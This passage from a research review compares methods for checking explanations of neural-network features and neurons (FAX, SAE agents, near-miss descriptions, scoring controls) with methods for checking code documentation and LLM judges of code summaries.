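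The best method, Linear Explanations, averaged a correlation of only about 0.2. It is the only one of the five designed to describe a neuron's whole range of activations instead of just the strongest. Two newer methods that use language models, MAIA and DnD, did no better than simpler ones, partly because their descriptions were often too specific.

How clearly Linear Explanations won depends on the starting estimate in Bayes' rule. The researchers used either a flat 5% or SigLIP's own estimate for each image. The table compares Linear Explanations with CLIP-Dissect, which came second on average:

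| Network | Starting estimate | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 0.126 | 0.102 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-50 | SigLIP | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.002 |
| ViT-B-16 | 5% | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.43 |
| ViT-B-16 | SigLIP | 0.245 | 0.157 | 0.004 |

The winning version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to produce its descriptions, so the second and fourth rows may favour it. It still came first on both networks with the flat estimate, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect could be due to chance.

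Human labels are not always the better reference, either. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description, or 100 ratings combined with its own estimates. Human ratings alone were the most accurate option only when there were more than about 1,000 per description. These figures are for untrained workers and everyday objects, which SigLIP recognises well. When three of the researchers labelled images themselves, their kappa was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for the workers in the same trial, so fewer, more careful raters might provide a much better reference.

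## Which checks could move between the two fields

Software engineers and interpretability researchers developed most of these checks separately, and each field lacks some that the other has. One check has already moved between the fields. To prove that a circuit stays close to its model, researchers give a verifier the same kind of query that engineers use to prove that two programs match.

Another check can move between the fields only if its requirements can be met in both. Most checks compare the explanation with the original system's output, so the tester must be able to run that system. This is nearly always possible with a network, but a COBOL program that calls CICS may not run outside a mainframe. If the explanation is in English, somebody has to turn its sentences into tests. The tester also has to decide what counts as a match, since a fee can be checked exactly but an activation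 can only come within some tolerance of the predicted value. No set of tests covers every input, so it helps if the explanation states the range it applies to. To check an explanation by intervention, the tester must also be able to change parts of the system one at a time.

| Check | Moves to | Runnable oracle | Words into tests | Match | Stated range | Separate parts | Published transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
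| Tests from each claim | networks | yes | yes | tolerance | helps | no | done for whole networks, partly done for features |
| Second check against faulty tests | networks | yes | yes | tolerance | helps | no | not found |
| Penalty for vagueness | networks | no | yes | none | no | no | partly done |
| Stated input range | networks | yes | yes | tolerance | yes | no | partly done |
| Mutants of the description | networks | yes | yes | tolerance | helps | no | partly done |
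| Proof of equivalence | networks | no | no | tolerance | yes | yes | done for small networks |
| Explanation-free baseline | code | no | no | none | no | no | partly done |
| Shuffled explanations | code | no | no | none | no | no | partly done |
| Repeated scoring | code | no | no | none | no | no | partly done |
| Predicting outputs from the text | code | yes | no | exact | helps | no | done |
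| Changing the element the text names | code | yes | yes | exact | helps | yes | not found |

The baseline, the shuffled explanations and the repeated scoring would take the least work to move between the fields, since they need little more than a set of graded summaries.

### Testing each claim about a network

Document testing turns each sentence of a code comment into tests and runs them on the real method. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built the fullest equivalent for networks in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (explainable AI). Their method, FAX, explains the decisions of networks that play Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained three networks with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one loses points for attacking monsters. An explanation that only describes sensible play would therefore miss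 how each network differs from the others.

FAX works as follows:

1. A language model chooses among four tools and drafts an explanation from their outputs. Two of the tools give approximate evidence, such as an estimate of how much each input contributed to the decision. The other two run the network itself. One of these shows what the network does in an edited game state, and the other searches for an edit that changes the decision.
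2. The model splits the draft into claims and notes the evidence for each. It marks a claim for testing if the claim rests on an approximate tool or on the model's own knowledge of the game, or conflicts with the game state.
3. It plans up to three tests for each marked claim, using only the two tools that run the network. The best tests are those whose result the claim predicts.
4. It labels each tested claim as refuted, corroborated or inconclusive.
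5. It rewrites the explanation, keeping corroborated claims, removing or correcting refuted ones, and leaving out or hedging inconclusive ones.

Suppose the draft explanation is that the network made a stone pickaxe to get iron. The model can remove the iron from the game state and run the network again. If the network still makes the pickaxe, FAX counts the claim as refuted. This verdict can be wrong if something else was also enough to make the network craft the pickaxe, because removing the iron would then change nothing. Ablation can make an important part look unimportant for the same reason.

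To score a finished explanation, a language model reads it and writes five predictions. Each consists of an edit to the game state and the action that the explanation implies. A program makes the edit, runs the network and checks whether it takes that action. The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged over 41 situations and three runs:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 |
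| Tools and a draft, no verification | 0.17 |
| The same, plus general reflection on the draft | 0.18 |
| Raw tool outputs on a dashboard | 0.20 |
| FAX | 0.46 |

FAX's score of 0.46 means that about 2.3 of the five predictions came true. The share of true statements in the explanation may be different, because the evaluator can draw a bad prediction from a true statement, and an explanation that covers only a few simple behaviours may lead to easier predictions than one that covers many. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using the score only to compare methods under the same evaluator.

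The comparison with reflection shows that rewriting alone did not produce the gain. When the researchers scored both versions of the same drafts together, FAX led by 0.22 and did better in 34 of the 41 situations. But FAX also ran the network more often, and the researchers did not test another method with the same number of extra runs that weren't tied to claims, so some of the gain may come from having more evidence. FAX may also benefit because its tests and its grading both edit the game state, and an explanation that reports the result of one edit makes it easy to predict the result of a similar one.

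The main comparison has no shuffled control either. A researcher could give the evaluator FAX's explanation of the diamond seeker and test its predictions on the network that avoids attacking monsters. If the score stayed near 0.46, the explanations would contain little that is specific to the network they describe.

This is a realistic worry, because general knowledge was enough on the paper's other task, which was to explain classifiers that predict diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. Guessing would score 0.5. The language model without tools scored 0.74, slightly more than FAX's 0.70. The researchers then removed each classifier's most important input, such as glucose for diabetes, and retrained the classifiers. The score without tools fell to 0.60 (the paper's text gives 0.68), while FAX scored 0.71. The language model had evidently been predicting what any reasonable classifier would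 output. Without its score as an explanation-free baseline, FAX's 0.70 would have looked like good evidence of faithfulness.

The transfer is less complete for features inside a network. In *SAGE* (2025), an agent proposes several hypotheses about an SAE feature, along with cases that should and should not activate it, then tests them and looks for gaps and contradictions in the results. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents a similar loop and reports how often a feature's description predicts its real activations, overall and for each category of test text.

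These agents write their own tests, so they can also write easy ones. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) avoids this by reserving separate texts for the evaluation. It also reverses the task: the agent gets a description and must find the matching feature. The agent can submit up to 64 texts at a time and see which features they activate, and then it names one feature. The evaluator tests that feature on the reserved texts and by using it to steer the model. An evaluator could also use reserved texts to check each claim in a finished explanation.

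### Faulty tests, vague claims and input ranges

A test written from an explanation can fail because the test is bad. To filter out bad tests, CASCADE regenerates the code from its documentation and ignores any test that the regenerated code also fails. Interpretability researchers already have a counterpart to regenerated code, the simulator that predicts activations from an explanation alone.

Suppose the explanation is "fires on 'stop' after a negation", and a model writes the test "Nobody stopped her", expecting the feature to fire. The real feature does not fire. If the simulator also predicts no activation, because the text contains "stopped" and not "stop", the model probably misread the explanation when it wrote the test. If the simulator predicts a strong activation, the explanation is probably wrong. No published study appears to combine the two steps this way.

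The filter might work less well for networks than for code. Kiecker and colleagues rely on evidence that language models write code more reliably than tests. No similar evidence supports trusting a simulator over a test writer, since both are language models interpreting the same short phrase. CASCADE reports nothing if even one test passes on the existing code and fails on the regenerated code. Simulators make so many small errors that this rule would suppress nearly every report. A version for networks would have to set an acceptable error rate.

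Vague explanations cause the opposite problem, because they give a tester nothing to refute. LegacyCodeBench gives documentation a behaviour score of zero if it makes no testable claim. FAX has no such rule, and a vague draft could pass through its verification almost unchanged. Its scoring discourages vagueness indirectly, because the evaluator has to write five predictions from each explanation and can only guess if it is vague. FAX's separate informativeness score, which a language model assigns, offers less protection. It averaged 0.90 with and without verification.

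A more direct penalty for vague explanations could follow Spec-Harness, in which Misu and colleagues alter a program's outputs and count how many altered outputs the specification rejects. For a feature, a program could take a text with the activating word marked, move the mark to another word and ask a model whether the explanation rules out the new position. "Related to stopping" would rule out fewer positions than "fires on 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'". Token-marking is similar, but it usually puts the wrong marks in different texts, where a model can identify them from the topic alone.

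A stated range of inputs would serve as a precondition for an explanation. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that a feature whose score changes with the corpus may be specific to one kind of text. An explanation of such a feature can hold on that text and fail elsewhere, so it should say where it applies. The proofs for circuits and SAEs already state their ranges, as regions around particular images or activations, but explanations in words rarely do.

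An explainer could choose an easy range to pass the check, much as Houdini's specifications passed because their preconditions ruled out every valid input. A researcher could guard against this by reporting how much of the feature's total activation falls inside the range. Suppose an explanation holds for 95% of texts "in conversations", but conversations account for only 40% of the feature's total activation. A reader who saw only the first number would not know that most of the feature's behaviour remains unexplained.

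### Near-miss descriptions

Interpretability researchers could mutate descriptions, as software testers mutate programs. They would write several incorrect versions of a description, each differing from the original in one respect, and count how many the tests reject.

Take the description "fires on 'stop' right after 'don't' or 'won't'", and suppose that it is correct. The following activations are invented. An ordinary test set contains "I don't stop" (9), "It won't stop now" (8) and two random texts that include none of these words (both 0). Three harder texts are "They never stop" (1), "We won't quit" (1) and "I don't think the bus will stop" (0). The feature counts as firing at 5 or more. The correct description fits all seven texts, and the table shows which texts reject each near miss:

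| Near-miss description | Four ordinary texts | "They never stop" | "We won't quit" | "I don't think the bus will stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" right after "don't" | reject | | | |
| "stop" anywhere | | reject | | reject |
| "stop" right after any negation | | reject | | |
| "stop" or a synonym right after "don't" or "won't" | | | reject | |
| Any word right after "don't" or "won't" | | | reject | reject |
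| "stop" anywhere after "don't" or "won't" | | | | reject |

The ordinary texts rule out one of the six near misses. The other five make the same predictions as the correct description on these texts, so they would get the same score under any formula. Three well-chosen texts are enough to rule them all out. A high score on the ordinary set would therefore support those five near misses as much as the correct description. We can see this by counting the near misses ruled out, without knowing which description is right.

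The result depends on the threshold, a problem that doesn't arise with fees. If "They never stop" had an activation of 4 and the threshold were 3, the correct description would fail on that text and "right after any negation" would pass. A correlation needs no threshold. With one value per text and all seven texts, the correct description scores 0.99 and the closest near misses score 0.77. On the four ordinary texts, they score the same. A researcher could report the gap between the correct description and the closest near misses next to the score.

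A near miss sometimes scores higher than the original description, in which case it is probably the better one. A near miss can also survive every test because it describes the feature equally well, just as some mutants of a program behave exactly like the original program.

The closest published work tests scoring formulas instead of test sets. Oikarinen and colleagues removed or added concept labels to imitate descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. In their example, a neuron that responds to pets is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall gives a perfect score to "animal", which is too broad, and precision gives a perfect score to "dog", which is too narrow. Only a formula that combines the two kinds of error, such as the overlap divided by the union, gives the top score to "pet" alone. The results were nearly identical when they replaced the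 random extra labels with real broader categories, which may be harder to detect because they are more plausible mistakes.

Zhang and Wang wrote descriptions with strong and moderate activations swapped, and they also used near misses to compare scoring methods. No published study appears to report how many near misses each description's own tests reject.

### Controls for graders of documentation

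When a model grades a code summary, researchers usually check its grades against human ones. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) puts this comparison on a scale where random grading scores 0 and the agreement among human raters scores 1. It also compares the model with a held-out human rater, whose grades it measures against those of the remaining raters.

Their data include the 1,163 code summaries from the study by Crupi and colleagues, each graded by three people. All three gave the same grade for content adequacy to 51% of the Java summaries and 32% of the Python ones. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human grades less than the held-out person did, on every criterion and in both languages. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

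On the summaries that people disagreed about, GPT-4-turbo seemed to judge content better than a person could. To test this, He and colleagues put a held-out person in the model's place. That person seemed to have the same advantage, so the apparent superiority came from how the researchers had selected the summaries. Like Chen's rules for neuron explanations, this control is meant to show what score the procedure itself can produce.

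Random grading is a weak baseline, though, and Chen's mark-counting rule easily beat it. For documentation, the equivalent of Chen's rule would be the best simple rule that never checks a summary against what the code does. One candidate is a rule based on length. In a case from *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), a judge praised a summary's readability even though the summary was full of details that the instructions excluded.

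Another candidate is a rule that scores a summary by the share of words it has in common with the code. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (Mastropaolo, Ciniselli and colleagues, 2023) compared such a rule with SIDE, a score from a model trained on code with suitable and unsuitable summaries. SIDE agreed better with developers than the rule did. Researchers who use large language models as judges could easily report the same comparison.

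The shuffled control would give the judge a summary with the wrong code. A randomly chosen program would make the test too easy, because almost any reader would notice that a summary about fees did not belong to a program that sorts names. A slightly changed version of the right program is a harder test. *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, mutation-based consistency testing, in which a model judges whether a human-written description still matches the code after a small change to the code.

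Pairs made up of a program and an altered copy have been used to test how well models understand code, but they could also serve as a control for graders. If a judge gives the summary "accounts below 500 pay 12" the same grade after somebody changes the 500 in the program to 600, the grade is little evidence of whether the summary is true.

Repeated scoring has moved to code, but apparently not yet to documentation. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked models to choose the better of two pieces of code, repeated the question, and added twelve kinds of irrelevant cue to the prompt. A distracting passage lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing the better test from 77% to 63%. Cues that favoured one of the two answers raised accuracy when that answer was right and lowered it when it was wrong, so an average over both cases could hide the effect. Some judges also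 had trouble answering in the required form. A general-purpose Qwen model did so only about 44% of the time, compared with 99% for a small Qwen model specialised in code.

For documentation, a researcher could reword each summary, change the judge's instructions and draw new samples of programs, then report the intraclass correlation, as van der Ben and colleagues do for features. This would be useful for LegacyCodeBench, where all five models' behaviour scores were within two points of each other. If newly generated inputs changed each score by that much, the ranking would not show which model was better.

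### Predicting outputs from documentation

The simulation score has a direct counterpart for code. A model reads the documentation without the code and predicts the output for a given input. A program then compares the prediction with the real output. Given the summary "accounts below 500 pay 12", the model would predict a fee of 0 at a balance of 1,250, but the routine would charge 12.

Eghbali and colleagues ran this check by having a model fill in 480 expected values in 253 tests of Python functions. They had first discarded any test that the same model could not complete when given the code, so the code would have scored 100%. With Documentary's descriptions instead, the model scored 74.2%, so it failed to recover about a quarter of the values that it could recover from the code.

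The paper reports no score for the signature and test alone, so it is less clear how much of the 74.2% comes from the descriptions. In the paper's example, the function sets a list of permitted web addresses, and the test checks the list's value when nobody has configured any. The right answer is `()`, an empty tuple. A comment in the test says that the value should be empty, which already gives the model most of the answer. With the other two descriptions, the model predicted an empty list, `[]`, which counts as wrong. Documentary's description mentioned a tuple, which led the model to the right answer.

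The same description adds that an empty tuple allows all addresses. The test never checks this claim, whose truth depends on another class. A description can therefore improve a prediction and still contain an unverified claim about who may connect to a server.

The developers' own descriptions, at 58.3%, may partly fill the gap. In another of the paper's datasets, only 47% of functions had any description. If the share was similar here, much of the 58.3% came from names and test code, and reading a good description would add about 16 percentage points.

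A fuller version of the experiment would compare four conditions: no description, another function's description, the real description and the code. It could also hide the names, as Misu and colleagues did when they tested specifications. They renamed every class `Solution` and every method `solve`, because a model can infer what code does from a name like BinarySearch without reading the code. This check would also require removing the comments from the tests.

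Measured predictions are still better evidence than opinions about a text's usefulness. In the same paper, 11 developers rated Documentary's descriptions at 3.76 out of 5 for help in understanding the code, compared with 2.58 for the originals, but they took 6.48 minutes per task with either. The group was small, so the study could have missed a modest difference in speed.

### Changing the code that a document names

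All the checks on documentation so far test behaviour. An explanation can pass them and still be wrong about the mechanism, like the explanation that the fee routine divides the balance by 1,000. Interventions would catch this error. The tester changes part of the program, uses the explanation to predict the result, and runs the changed program to check the prediction.

The table compares two explanations of the routine, using a customer with a balance of 1,250 as the example. According to the first, a three-digit field drops the leading digits, and the customer pays 12 if the remaining number is below 500. According to the second, the routine divides the balance by 1,000 and charges 12 if the remainder is below 500.

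| Change to the program | Fee expected from "short field" | Fee expected from "division" | Actual fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 500 becomes 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The field gets a fourth digit | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Only the last change distinguishes the two explanations. The division explanation does not mention the field, so it implies that the field's width makes no difference. The tester therefore has to change what an explanation omits as well as what it mentions, much as causal scrubbing replaces the activations that are irrelevant according to the explanation.

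No published study appears to test documentation in this way. Ferenczi and colleagues use a similar technique in their Locksmith Loop, which makes the same change to a COBOL program and its Java translation and checks that the two still agree. They do this to reach untested code, and their method involves no explanations.

Khatib and colleagues also change programs, but they do it to test the explainer. They ask a model to summarise the original and the changed version, and a person checks whether the change can be identified from the two summaries. In one example, a function that should return the first item of a heap, which is the smallest, returns the last item instead. GPT-4 described both versions as returning the smallest. Across 150 changed versions of 50 human-written programs, the change was identifiable from GPT-4's summaries in 49.3% of cases and from GPT-5.2's in 85.3%. On a separate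 set of programs that GPT-4 had helped to write, its rate was 76.5% for single functions and 17.3% for multithreaded programs.

These rates combine two kinds of failure. Sometimes the second summary is false, as with the heap. In other cases, both summaries are true but omit the detail that changed. In one program, a function stopped returning its result, and neither summary had mentioned the return value. Such a summary is incomplete, though its reader may not have wanted that much detail. Comparing the changed program's behavior with the predictions of a fixed explanation would make these failures easier to tell apart, because an explanation that omits the detail would make no prediction about it, rather than a wrong one.

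Rewriting a line of code is a cruder intervention than activation patching, which replaces one value during one run with a value the system produces on another input. A rewritten line affects every run and may create a program that nobody would write. With a debugger, a tester could replace a single value instead. IBM's testing tool already stops COBOL programs and places prepared answers in memory. The same technique could be used to save the value of SHORT-BAL from a run with a balance of 700 and insert it into a run with a balance of 1,250, just before the comparison. The fee should then change from 12 to 0 if it depends only on that field. This would be a true interchange intervention, and code suits it better than a network does because a variable has a name and definite boundaries.

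### Tolerances and intent

The main obstacle in the other direction is the lack of exact answers. FAX avoids it because a game-playing network either takes the predicted action or does not. But anyone who tests claims about features has to choose a tolerance. Nearly every explanation will fail under a strict tolerance, and almost none will fail under a loose one. Proofs have the same difficulty, and they do not yet cover a whole language model, though they can bound how far a small network or a single layer departs from its replacement.

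Neither field can borrow a method for recovering intent, because running a system shows only what it does. Language models sometimes appear to recover intent when code resembles a well-known algorithm. Khatib and colleagues changed a merge sort program so that it split its list at a third of its length instead of half, and GPT-4 described the change and called it a mistake. It could do so because merge sort normally splits lists in half and the rest of the program still resembled it. Textbooks don't cover which customers of a particular bank should pay 12, so a model that called the three-digit field a mistake would be guessing.
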